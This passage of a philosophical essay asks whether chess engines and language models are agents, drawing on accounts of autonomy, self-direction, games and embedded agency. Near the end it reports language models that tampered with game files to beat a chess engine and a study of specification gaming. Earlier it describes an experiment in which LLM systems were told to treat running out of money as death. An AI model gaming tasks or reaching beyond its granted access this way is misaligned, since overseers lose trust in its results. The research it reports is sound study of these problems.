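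Other writers in this tradition disagree on this point. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a strong position that ties autonomy to a metabolism, and so tends to deny it to current machines, and a softer one that allows artificial forms of self-maintenance. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, requires both an organisation that closes on itself and an internal goal, and says that only organisms have shown both so far. Tomczyk notes that none of the three conditions refers to life, and expects that an autonomous system, if someone built one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. Tomczyk also argues that a person and a machine can together form an autonomous agent, with the person supplying the self-maintenance. On that view, a grandmaster and her analysis engine might qualify together,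 though the engine doesn't qualify alone.

*On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (Moreno, 2018) separates the question of which agent is the simplest we know of from the question of which is the simplest that could exist, whether it arose naturally or in a laboratory. Moreno argues that even if we try to answer the second question by building candidates, we still have to study how living things produced agents, both to understand paradoxical borderline cases and to learn how to make artificial agents.

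In *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) argue that in the most basic organisms, building oneself and acting on the environment are two aspects of a single organisation, so that a bacterium's sensing and moving are part of its metabolism. In a chess computer these are separate, since the program plays chess while people and other machines make the chips.

### Language models

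Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. On individuality, they point out that people build and maintain the model, and that it is hard to say whether the system is the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it processes. On norms, they argue that the model's standard of success comes from a training process that people designed, and that failure does not threaten the model.

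They also say that a model doesn't detect its mistakes unless someone prompts it to check for them. This evidence is weaker now that developers train models to check and revise their reasoning before answering. But the main argument doesn't depend on this evidence, because training would still determine what counts as a mistake.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less definite about whether a model is the source of its interactions. It does nothing until a prompt arrives, which suggests that it isn't. But each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes the conditions for its later output. Memory, tools and planning routines add to this effect. They therefore say that language models fail this condition only partially. They call a system like ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can take part in a conversation without having purposes of its own.

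### An engine that earns its electricity

If the trouble with machines is that nothing depends on what they do, we could make something depend on it. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this with six systems built on language models. Each had a long-term memory, tools, internet access and a budget. Every call to the model cost money, and the team treated running out of money as death. Nobody assigned the systems a task, though people created accounts for them and repaired faults.

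All six systems exhausted a starting balance of $600 before earning enough to keep going. From 9 May the team kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one system had compiled. Masumori and colleagues remark that a model good at solving the problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the problems that affect its own survival.

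The systems became more active without prompting, but this followed a change in their instructions. The team removed the original software's statements that the systems had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, and described them as artificial life instead. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't cleanly separate the systems' own development from the effect of the new description. They don't claim to have created full autonomy, and the systems still depended on the allowance when the paper was written.

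A chess engine could support itself more easily, since it is already good at something people pay for. Suppose an owner enters an engine in tournaments, pays its electricity bill out of the prize money, and switches it off for good if the account runs out. Winning then helps keep the engine running, which is the kind of feedback between behaviour and self-maintenance that Barandiaran and colleagues want models of agency to include. But the engine would play the same moves however much money was in the account. The bacterium in their table qualifies because the way it regulates its swimming depends on its metabolism. An engine would be closer to this if it entered more tournaments when its balance fell, or accepted a safe draw when second prize was enough to pay the bill.

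The engine would still not define its own individuality. The money buys electricity, but the engine's parts don't need the engine in order to keep existing. The threat exists only because the owner enforces it, and she could change her mind and restart the program. We can remove this weakness by supposing that the chips wear out, that the engine orders and pays for replacements, and that the only copy of its network is in memory that loses its contents without power. Playing, earning and repair would then depend on one another, and if they stopped, the engine would cease to exist without anyone enforcing a rule.

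This engine would seem to satisfy the 2009 definition. It would need technicians and chip factories, but needing others can't alone disqualify it. Kittens need their mothers, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that agents depend on other agents to develop and survive. Barandiaran's 2025 paper mentions that robots rely on people for their design and continued existence, but uses this as a reason not to *begin* an explanation of agency with robots.

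Suppose a second engine runs the same search and plays the same moves, but its owner pays for everything. On the 2009 definition, only the first engine is an agent. That is a strange result if the question is what makes a move the engine's own action, because both engines choose their moves in the same way. It makes more sense if we are asking whether anything is at stake for the engine when it plays. Barandiaran and colleagues present their definition as one of minimal agency, meaning whatever separates the simplest agents from things that are not agents, but they say they don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word.

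The first engine would also have a larger environment than the second, because it would have to deal with tournament organisers, electricity prices and chip suppliers as well as the chessboard. However, the definition does not require an agent's environment to be open-ended.

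## Self-direction: choosing and giving up one's goals

Some philosophers think that full agency consists in self-direction, the power to adopt, endorse, revise or give up one's own goals. A grandmaster can decide that she has given enough of her life to chess and stop playing. A chess engine plays to win only because somebody built it that way, and this would still be true if it paid for its own electricity.

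### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt's 1971 account of persons is based on desires about other desires. Wanting to play one more online game at midnight is a first-order desire. You may also wish that you didn't want to play, which is a second-order desire. Frankfurt says you have a second-order volition when you want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act, and he holds that only beings with such volitions are persons.

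Frankfurt's best-known examples are two drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on, so his will isn't free. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He can still reason about how to get the drug, and he acts when he takes it, but he is not a person in Frankfurt's sense. McDonald explains that Frankfurt wanted a sense of "person" that captured what people find most important and most troubling in their own lives. He therefore rejected P. F. Strawson's definition, on which anything with both consciousness and a body is a person, because it also fits animals.

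A chess engine is at best a wanton. It compares moves, but it has no attitude toward choosing the one with the highest score. Even for people, it isn't obvious why a second-order desire should count as what someone really wants. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that it is only one more desire, and that a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to his cravings. The midnight player's wish to lose interest in chess might come only from her father's nagging, which she would also like to be rid of.

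### Looking for the agent among the motives

David Velleman thought Frankfurt had exposed a flaw in the standard theory of action, which explained Larry's trip to the barber by a desire and a belief. In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, loses his temper, and ends the friendship. Afterwards he realises that old grievances had already made him want to end it. The desire caused his behaviour and made sense of it, but he may feel that his resentment caused what he said and that he took no part. *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of this as the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

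Velleman looked for a motive that nobody can disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If you ask whether you have good reason to keep this desire, you are already acting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman held that such a motive *is* the agent, functionally speaking.

Michael Bratman agreed that the standard theory doesn't explain self-government, but he didn't think the explanation requires a motive that can't be disowned. He appealed instead to policies about which desires to treat as reasons. Suppose a player decides never to let a wish for revenge influence her choice of opening. The wish may come back before every game against a certain rival, but she gives it no weight. Bratman thinks the policy speaks for her because it helps to make her the same planner over time and settles which desires count when she deliberates. She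 can also re-examine it. Some engines have a setting called contempt that makes them less willing to accept a draw against a weaker opponent. The setting also lasts from game to game and affects which results count as good, but a person chooses it and the engine can't reconsider it.

Alfred Mele defends the standard theory against both of them. He points out that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things. He also argues that a person can disown a motive and still take part in the action it causes. The man who quarrelled with his friend did quarrel with him, though in a defective way. Mele adds that the theory was meant to explain only what it is to do something intentionally, so it hasn't failed if it leaves self-controlled, wholehearted or free action unexplained.

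Mele's reply is convincing about the definition of agency. Velleman and Bratman describe something worth having, but they explain it by contrast with people who act without it, such as the man, whose action was defective but still an action.

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, agrees with Velleman that the standard theory leaves the agent out, but thinks that adding more mental states, as Bratman does, repeats the mistake. She describes someone who decides not to take a chocolate, and someone who lets the telephone ring because he doesn't want to be disturbed. Both do something intentionally, but neither makes a movement that a desire could have caused. Hornsby concludes that when we ask for a reason, we want to learn something about the person, not about the cause of an event. Similarly, after her last tournament, the grandmaster may give up chess just by not entering the next one.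 An engine that nobody switches on isn't abstaining from chess in this way.

### Becoming one agent

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that a movement is your action only if it comes from you as a whole, not just from whichever impulse happened to be strongest. People achieve this unity by choosing on principles they can endorse. By acting, you also make yourself into someone who can act. She counts other animals as agents too, since she thinks instinct does for them roughly what principles do for us. We have to choose our principles because we are aware of our impulses and can ask whether to follow them.

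McDonald objects that this account doesn't adequately allow for responsibility when people act wrongly or irrationally. If a man steals because greed has got the better of him, the theft seems not to come from him as a whole, so it isn't fully his action and we can't fully blame him. Korsgaard can answer that a defective action is still an action, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house. But then complete unity is a standard for acting well, and someone who falls short of it still acts. Mele made the same point about Velleman's and Bratman's accounts.

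Korsgaard's argument also assumes that agency has a nature from which we can derive such standards. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, doubts this. He compares agency with art, where disagreement about what counts as art is part of the practice, and thinks the comparison undermines the traditional form of arguments like Korsgaard's.

### Trying to win for the sake of playing

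Games are a good test of these ideas because players take up a goal that they didn't have an hour earlier and drop it when the game ends. The philosopher Bernard Suits built his definition of games on this in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In short, to play a game is to make a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Reiland, in *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, gives the full version, which has three parts:

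1. The player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs, the prelusory goal.
2. The player uses only means that the rules permit, and the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
3. The player accepts the rules just because they make this activity possible.

In golf the prelusory goal is to get a ball into a hole, which would be easy by hand. Chess fits less well, because nobody can identify a checkmate without using the rules. The third part does apply to many chess players, who could knock over the opponent's king at any time but choose to play by the rules.

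In *Games*, C. Thi Nguyen (2020) develops Suits's idea into an account of agency. He distinguishes the goal of a game, what you aim at while playing, from your purpose in playing it. If you start a game of charades to entertain your friends but compete so fiercely that everyone is miserable, you may achieve the goal and fail completely in your purpose. A professional who plays for the prize money has to achieve the goal to fulfil the purpose, and Nguyen calls this achievement play. In striving play, you take on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

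Nguyen's evidence for striving play includes his racquetball games with his wife. They are evenly matched and enjoy playing, and he imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. Someone who only wanted to win should accept. Nguyen tries hard to win every game, but he thinks it would be quite reasonable to refuse the lessons because they would spoil the games.

During the game, however, the player has to forget this larger purpose. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) imagines a chess player who always keeps it in mind. In a game without a clock, she would have a reason to delay checkmate to prolong the struggle, and she would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing. To become absorbed, she must treat winning as if it were worth having for its own sake. Nguyen describes this as a temporary agency inside the player's overall agency. She chooses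 her moves within the temporary agency but uses her overall agency to monitor whether the game is still worth playing, so she will stop for a fire alarm or a message from a friend in distress.

Nguyen argues that players acquire a new goal, against the objection that they just concentrate on one they already had. When a party game goes badly and everyone agrees to stop, he says, winning comes to seem pointless to the players, rather than valuable but outweighed. He contrasts such disposable goals with our basic values, which he thinks would take significant time and effort to change.

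In this picture, a player absorbed in a game is as single-minded as Stockfish. They differ in that the engine has something like the inner layer but lacks the outer one.

### Losing to a child, catching a train, giving up chess

A father playing chess with his six-year-old daughter may leave his queen where she can take it. Suits calls someone who follows the rules of chess without trying to win a "trifler". The father has a good reason to be one, because he wants his daughter to enjoy the game. Stockfish can also play badly if someone lowers its strength, but then a person has made that decision. An ordinary engine has no means of treating the child's pleasure as a reason to play a weak move.

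A player who resigns an even position because her train leaves in ten minutes is weighing the game against something outside it. Chess programs can resign too, usually when their score has stayed below a set limit for several moves. This rule depends only on the position on the board, so a program that follows it will never resign a good position for a reason outside the game.

We could build a program that did both. It would need a second layer with several goals, such as keeping a child interested and finishing by six o'clock, and a way of choosing between playing to win, playing to lose and stopping. The father and the traveller show that they have several goals and can rank them, but not that they chose those goals. The father may never have asked himself whether to care about his daughter's happiness.

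The grandmaster who gives up chess comes closer to choosing her goals. If she stops because she wants to see more of her family, she has ranked two goals, as the traveller did. But she may stop because she has come to think that being good at chess was never worth what she gave up for it, which means she has changed her mind about the value of the goal itself. A two-layer program could drop a goal that no longer served another one, but to do what she does in the second case, it would have to be able to reconsider the value of its highest goals.

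### Committed to the rules

The father gives up the aim of winning but still follows the rules. The philosopher John Haugeland thought that this commitment to the rules was essential to understanding anything as a chess piece. As *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains, he held that we recognise rooks and pawns because we know the standards that constitute the game. To play, we need what he called mundane skills, which are reliable abilities to recognise the pieces and deal with them as the rules require. We also need to be able to tell when something on the board breaks the rules, and to refuse to accept it. If your opponent moves a rook diagonally, you object rather than change your mind about how rooks move, and if nobody will put the rook back, you stop treating the game as chess.

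*Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* develops a similar view and stresses that rules have a social dimension. A chess player answers to her opponent, and perhaps to an arbiter, as well as to her own conscience.

Stockfish has a counterpart of the skills, since it generates only legal moves. It doesn't need any commitment to the rules, because its code gives it no way to break them. A person could cheat by moving a pawn while her opponent is away from the board, but usually doesn't. A language model can make an illegal move and may then carry on as if nothing had happened. Haugeland's complaint about artificial intelligence in general was that computers "don't give a damn."

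His account explains why we might hesitate to say that Stockfish *plays* chess in the way its opponent does, but it doesn't give us a condition on agency. A boy who moves a pawn while his sister isn't looking has no commitment to the rules, but he is certainly acting, with a goal and for a reason.

### Goals that came from somebody else

People often deny that machines are agents because their goals come from us. Set out in full, the argument about chess engines is:

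1. An agent has goals of its own.
2. A chess engine's makers assigned it the goal of winning.
3. A goal that somebody else assigned to a system is not the system's own.
4. Therefore, a chess engine is not an agent.

DeepMind decided what AlphaZero should aim for. Chai and Railton (2026) say in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents, leaving the systems free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Exposing the enemy king is one of AlphaZero's sub-goals, which it pursues only because doing so helps it win. But Chai and Railton add that the general idea of agency doesn't require goals to come from outside. Animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more flexible when circumstances change.

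Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, agrees that assigned goals are not the system's own, but still grants such systems minimal agency. Popa's main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It can learn new warning signs and set itself sub-goals, but the goal of getting patients to seek help belongs to the people who designed and approved it. Similarly, if scientists made artificial organisms that reproduce, to save the cost of building each generation, the goal would belong to the scientists. Popa says that only more advanced agents, such as human adults, act in pursuit of their own goals. This distinction matters to Popa because it affects who is held responsible. If the program wrongly decides that a patient has recovered, Popa wants us to examine its designers' goals and choices instead of blaming the software.

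Popa takes the idea of minimal agency from Barandiaran and colleagues but uses only their opening description. Their full definition excludes chess engines, so Popa's position needs a weaker one. A definition that requires only goal-directed behaviour would be enough.

The premise that an assigned goal can't be one's own is harder to defend. A soldier who holds a bridge on her commander's orders is acting, and so is an employee who spends the day on a report that only his manager wants. They may have made these goals their own by accepting them, out of loyalty or for the salary, but people also act on basic drives they never accepted. Nobody chooses to feel hunger or to want company, and a newborn baby acts on these desires without first reviewing them.

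Sheepdogs show that the difference that matters can't be that DeepMind had plans for AlphaZero while evolution had none for us. Breeders selected sheepdogs for generations, for human purposes, to want to herd sheep. A sheepdog didn't accept this goal and can't reflect on it, but it is plainly doing something when it runs round the flock to cut off a straggler. Popa traces animals' goals to survival and reproduction, and those of AI systems to the problems people want to solve, but the sheepdog's herding has both origins.

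The dog also eats, rests and avoids danger, so it arguably has needs that give it norms of its own. That may be a good reason to treat dogs and engines differently, but it is the argument from self-maintenance, which doesn't depend on where an engine's goal came from.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also rejects classifying agents by the source of their goals, and instead asks whether anyone holds a mandate over the system. A mandate is an authorisation to act on a person's behalf, which that person can revoke. A coding assistant working for a developer has a mandate and is a delegated agent. A game-playing agent trained by self-play has none, so Ferreira calls it autonomous, even if its goals came from outside. This distinction applies only to systems that already meet Ferreira's minimum requirements for agency, so it can't show that AlphaZero is an agent. It does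 help clarify the complaint that a system's goal is "assigned", which can mean that somebody else supplied the goal or that the system is working for somebody else.

The argument fails because "goals of its own" has two meanings. It could mean goals that actually guide what the system does. An agent needs goals in that sense, but an assigned goal can guide a system too, as the sheepdog's does. It could also mean goals that the system has considered and could give up. An engine has no such goals, but neither does the sheepdog, so an agent doesn't need them. The argument seems to work only if we use the first meaning when we accept that agents need goals of their own, and the second when we deny that the engine has any.

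### Can anyone choose all their goals?

Even human adults can't meet the strongest version of the requirement. If the grandmaster gives up chess for a reason, something else must already matter to her, such as her family or her health. If she chose to care about that too, she presumably had a reason, which would depend on something else that already mattered to her. Eventually there must be a goal that she didn't choose on the basis of any other.

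A human player could drop a goal for no reason, but that wouldn't make her more self-directed. A chess engine could draw a random number before each game and, one time in a hundred, try to lose its queen as fast as possible. Nobody would have assigned it that goal for that particular game, but it would be no more self-directed than Stockfish.

People's deepest goals can also change through experience, neither randomly nor deliberately. Nguyen describes the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that we try out new jobs, hobbies and political allegiances, and that our goals slowly shift as we find out what suits us. A player might discover this way that she enjoys teaching more than competing. She doesn't need to derive the change from a higher goal, but she must be able to notice that something she wanted has disappointed her.

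Self-direction therefore has to mean revising some goals in the light of others and of experience. Plausibly, every agent must be able to take up and drop subordinate goals, because a creature that kept pushing at a blocked route would hardly be goal-directed. Stockfish can do this, since it will abandon an attack on a queen as soon as its own king is in danger. Animals commonly weigh final goals against one another, as when a bird leaves its food because a hawk has appeared, but a simpler creature with a single goal could still act. Frankfurt proposed, plausibly, that a person must be able to ask whether their final goals are worth having. Stockfish can't do that, so it isn't a person, but it could still be an agent.

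## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Stockfish is a program, so it needs a computer to run on and some way of getting its moves to the board. Suppose it runs on a laptop beside a wooden chess set, and an assistant types in the opponent's moves and makes Stockfish's replies by hand. We could describe the assistant as part of the chess player, as part of its surroundings, or as the person who is really playing. A system's environment is whatever lies outside its boundary and affects it or is affected by it, so we can't say what Stockfish's environment is until we have drawn that boundary.

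### Three definitions and an assistant

The textbook definition is the most permissive. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, count anything as an agent if we can view it as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a software agent uses strings of bits for both. The laptop takes in typed moves and displays its own, so it is an agent with or without the assistant. Stockfish is only part of this agent, because they define an agent as a program together with the computing device that runs it.

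Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig would not be much troubled by this, since they are willing to treat even a clock as a simple agent that perceives nothing. They describe the notion of an agent as a "tool for analyzing systems" that isn't meant to divide the world into agents and everything else. This helps explain why, as Wong noticed, their textbook assumes without argument that artificial systems are agents. It also means their definition can't settle whether a chess engine really is an agent.

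Maes, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, adds a condition on the environment. An agent is a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment, which it senses and acts on directly. Maes contrasts agents with the "closed" systems of traditional artificial intelligence, and gives chess playing as an example of the isolated skills that traditional research concentrated on. With a closed system, a human operator notices a problem, describes it in symbols the system can process, and then carries out the answer. The assistant at the chessboard does exactly this. ("Closed" here describes the system's indirect connection to the world, and not an environment where rules fix every possibility.)

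If we connect Stockfish directly to a chess website, it no longer needs an operator, but it still isn't clear that the environment is dynamic enough for Maes. The position stays the same while the engine calculates, although its clock runs down. Russell and Norvig call such an environment semidynamic. Maes also expects an agent to have several competing goals, like a robot that has to collect objects and keep its battery charged, whereas the engine's only goal is to win. But Maes uses these contrasts to describe a style of research and doesn't present each as a necessary condition.

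Franklin and Graesser's definition requires an agent to be "situated within and a part of" an environment. The agent must sense this environment and act on it over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it senses later. A designer may supply the agenda. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser admit that a thermostat counts as an agent under this definition.

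Stockfish seems to pass too, since each of its moves helps determine the next position the assistant types in. But when Franklin and Graesser explain the definition, they add that no other entity should have to feed an agent its input or interpret and use its output, a requirement the definition itself doesn't include. With an assistant, Stockfish meets the definition but not this added requirement, while on a website it plausibly meets both.

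The extra requirement is too strong if it excludes every helper. In blindfold chess, a player calls out her moves and someone else may move the pieces for her, but nobody thinks the helper is playing. What the helper is free to decide seems to matter more. An assistant who always makes Stockfish's move works as one of its effectors, much as a motor would. If she considers each move and sometimes prefers her own, Stockfish is only her adviser. Someone watching the game couldn't tell the two arrangements apart until the assistant first overruled the engine.

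*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes definitions by all these writers and finds that accounts of agency differ mainly in how much intention, purpose and autonomy they require. The example of the assistant shows that they also differ over what may come between an agent and the things it affects.

### Efficacy and the virtual board

Dung turns this last difference into a scale. His third dimension of agency, efficacy, is the extent to which a system's goal-directed behaviour affects the world without going through anyone else. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information for a human to act on. Its efficacy is low if it controls something itself while a human supervises and corrects it, and high if it can act successfully on the physical world without human help. Stockfish with an assistant therefore has no efficacy, even if she never overrules it.

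Stockfish comes a little closer to acting on an environment when it plays on a website. Dung says an AI system in a video game acts on an environment, but rates its efficacy as low because the environment is only virtual. The same would presumably apply to a virtual chessboard.

Russell and Norvig distinguish environments by how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, what it perceives and its goals, rather than by whether the environment is real or artificial. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the physical world, but the lighting never changes and it can only accept or reject each part. A program that flies a simulated Boeing 747 has a far more demanding environment.

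Chess gives another reason not to dismiss virtual environments. Unlike a landing in a flight simulator, a checkmate on a screen is the real thing, so an engine whose goal is to win at chess can fully achieve it on a virtual board. Dung's low score is a reasonable measure of how much of the physical world the engine can change, but it doesn't show that the engine has failed to act on what its goal is about.

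The scale also applies to people. Dung accepts that patients with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. They are agents and score highly on his other four dimensions, but they lack efficacy. If such a patient plays chess by looking at squares while a nurse moves the pieces, she has the same efficacy in the game as Stockfish with its assistant.

By contrast, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that a brain's capacity for agency is no smaller just because the body can't carry out intended actions. They compare this with a poker player who makes the best decisions but loses because of bad cards. The same decisions would probably have won with different cards.

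Much of this disagreement arises because Kagan and colleagues focus on the capacity to choose actions, while Dung's third dimension measures what the chosen actions can achieve unaided. Neither makes efficacy a condition of being an agent, since the only requirement Dung places on every agent is minimal goal-directedness. Stockfish can therefore still be an agent even if needing an assistant limits what it can do by itself.

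### Outside the game and inside the world

Franklin and Graesser treat the agent as part of its environment, but traditional models of rational action separate the two and connect them only by fixed inputs and outputs. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two imaginary characters to explain why this is a simplification. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only by pressing buttons. He can therefore treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

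Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four ways in which an embedded agent like her differs from Alexei:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't store a complete model of it.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as its environment.

Programmers model a chess engine like Alexei, as a player outside the game. Stockfish's search covers pieces, squares and legal moves, but not the laptop it runs on. It can evaluate what follows if the opponent brings out a queen, but not if the opponent disconnects the power cable. Yet the laptop is in Emmy's position, because it is as much a part of the room as the chess set is. Heat can disrupt its calculations, and anyone with access to its files can alter the program.

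The clock is a partial exception. Calculation uses up time, and a player who runs out can lose, so an engine has to ration its calculation. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, built such limits into a formal measure of intelligence for agents whose environment does their computing, can modify them, and limits their time and space.

Stockfish also falls short of Alexei in that it has the exact rules of chess but can't work out everything that follows from them. Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but he knows all the consequences of each possible game's rules.

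Being outside the game makes it easy to say what choosing is. If *f*(*a*) is the value of the outcome of action *a*, the player works out *f* for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. A minimax search approximates this by trying out each move in turn. Emmy can't do it so simply, because her decision is one of the facts about the world that she is trying to model. Suppose she works out from her own make-up that she is certain not to sacrifice her knight. If she then asks how likely she would be to win if she did sacrifice it, the usual formula gives

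*P*(win | sacrifice) = *P*(win and sacrifice) / *P*(sacrifice) = 0/0,

which has no value.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a stranger failure. A program can take either $5 or $10 and should take as much money as it can. It first spends some time searching for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking $5 earns more than taking $10, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

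The program should end up with $10, but given enough time it takes the $5, because it finds a proof of the statement "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get nothing". Finding this proof would make the program take the $5, and that would make the statement true. The first part would be true because the program would get $5. The second part would be true because, in logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, and the program wouldn't have taken the $10. A proof of the statement would therefore guarantee its truth, and by Löb's theorem, if you can prove this about a statement, you can prove the statement itself.

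Stockfish avoids this trap because its search tries out moves without first predicting which one the program will choose. People are embedded in the world but usually take the $10 anyway. Demski and Garrabrant consider it an open problem to describe formally how people do this. A clean separation from the environment can't be a condition of agency, since no human would meet it.

An embedded system can sometimes still have clearly defined inputs and outputs. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) show this in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* for worlds like the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which Dennett imagined a chess player. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The next state of a block of cells therefore depends only on the block and the one-cell-wide ring around it. For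 the block's state two steps ahead, the ring has to be two cells wide.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if this surrounding ring is the same as the block's inputs, we can describe the block exactly as an agent that exchanges observations and actions with a separate environment. Alexei's picture can therefore be accurate for a player inside the world, as long as the world affects her only through her inputs. A chess computer roughly satisfies this condition during a normal game, but not if someone accidentally unplugs it.

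### Four choices of frame

If we can draw the boundary in more than one place, whether something is an agent may depend on where we draw it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that it always does. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition but divide it into four properties: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to that goal. They argue that to find any of these properties in a system, we first have to make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. A reference frame is a set of four such choices.

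Their examples of the boundary include a person holding a stick, who may or may not count the stick as part of herself depending on what she is doing with it. In chess, we could draw AlphaZero's boundary around the network and the search together, so that its actions are moves on the board. Or we could draw it around the network alone, so that its outputs are probabilities and an estimate of the result, and the search is part of its environment. The choice affects how well the system plays, since AlphaZero is much stronger with its search than without it.

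The source of an action depends on which variables we include in a causal model. Abel and colleagues take this point from Kenton and colleagues, who test for agents by changing what a system's actions do. When we apply the test by changing how the queen moves, we find an agent in a model that includes AlphaZero's training, but not in a model with only the finished network and the board.

Goals are harder to identify, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A program that loses a chess game in twenty moves might be trying to win and playing badly, trying to lose, or trying to play exactly those twenty moves. Its play also fits a reward of zero for every outcome, since every move is then equally good. We can rule out the absurd goals only by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

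Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we count. The imitation network plays different moves in different positions, so in one sense it adapts to its opponent. But it is a fixed rule that always gives the same ratings for the same position, so someone who counts only changes to the rule would say that it never adapts.

Abel and colleagues' argument about the boundary is weaker than it looks. They require only that an agent have a boundary, and then show that observers can draw several. Barandiaran and colleagues already accept that observers can divide up the world however they like, which is why they require an agent to mark *itself* off from its environment. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats their reason, that if an outside agent drew the boundary, another agent would have to draw that agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues' argument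 works for a chess engine, which doesn't maintain a boundary of its own, but it needs more support for a bacterium.

Kagan and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of the perspective rather than the system, so it cannot be an objective feature of anything.

This doesn't follow. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and both are objective facts about her. Likewise, it could be an objective fact that AlphaZero adapts when we include its training and doesn't when we leave it out. But the comparison with motion is limited, because physicists can calculate the passenger's speed in one frame from her speed in another, whereas Abel and colleagues don't yet have a mathematical definition of a frame and leave open how we should choose one.

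The proposal that Kagan and colleagues prefer also seems to need a frame. They say a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it transforms information. AlphaZero's rules change in this way during training, when each round of games alters the network, but stay fixed afterwards. Whether AlphaZero meets the condition therefore depends on whether we include the training in the system, the sort of choice that Abel and colleagues describe.

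### Reaching past the board

Designers choose a frame when they decide what a program can sense and do. Russell and Norvig warn that someone who writes both an agent and its simulated world may be tempted to let the agent "peek" at the variable that stores the world's true state. They insist that the agent must work out the state from its percepts alone. They also point out that a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects might bring in dirt every morning and quickly clean it up.

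In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported something similar with chess. It told language models to beat a chess engine, and the models sometimes interfered with the game's files instead of relying on legal moves. AlphaZero could not have done this, because its only possible outputs were moves.

The models' environment included the files as well as the chessboard, because their outputs could change those files. The people who set up such a test decide the limits of the environment by the access they give the models, not by what they call the task. A model instructed to win at chess can still act on the rest of the computer if it has access, just as a person playing chess can still cheat despite the rules.

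The models' motives are unclear. An instruction to beat the engine leaves open whether changing the files counts, so a model that changed them might have misread the task, or might have recognised that nobody wanted this and done it anyway. Similar behaviour occurs outside chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight sets of tasks in which a model could score highly by doing something unintended, five of which didn't involve writing code. Every model tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight sets. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning made it substantially more common, and countermeasures applied while the models were running reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

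These cases also suggest that the choice of frame is not entirely arbitrary. An observer who assumed that a language model could only make chess moves would have to treat a changed file as a fault in the game. Someone who included the files in the environment could recognise the change as one of the model's actions and predict that it might happen again.

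## What makes an environment open-ended, and whether an agent needs one

A language model that can change files has more to deal with than a chess engine that can only output moves, but that isn't enough to make its environment open-ended. Writers use "open-ended" in at least six senses. They may mean that an environment has too many states to list, that the agent doesn't know its rules, or that the rules or the other players keep changing. They may also mean that something in the environment keeps producing novelty, that the things in it have uses nobody could list beforehand, or that the agent has no complete model of its task. Chess is open-ended in only some of these senses.

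### How large chess is

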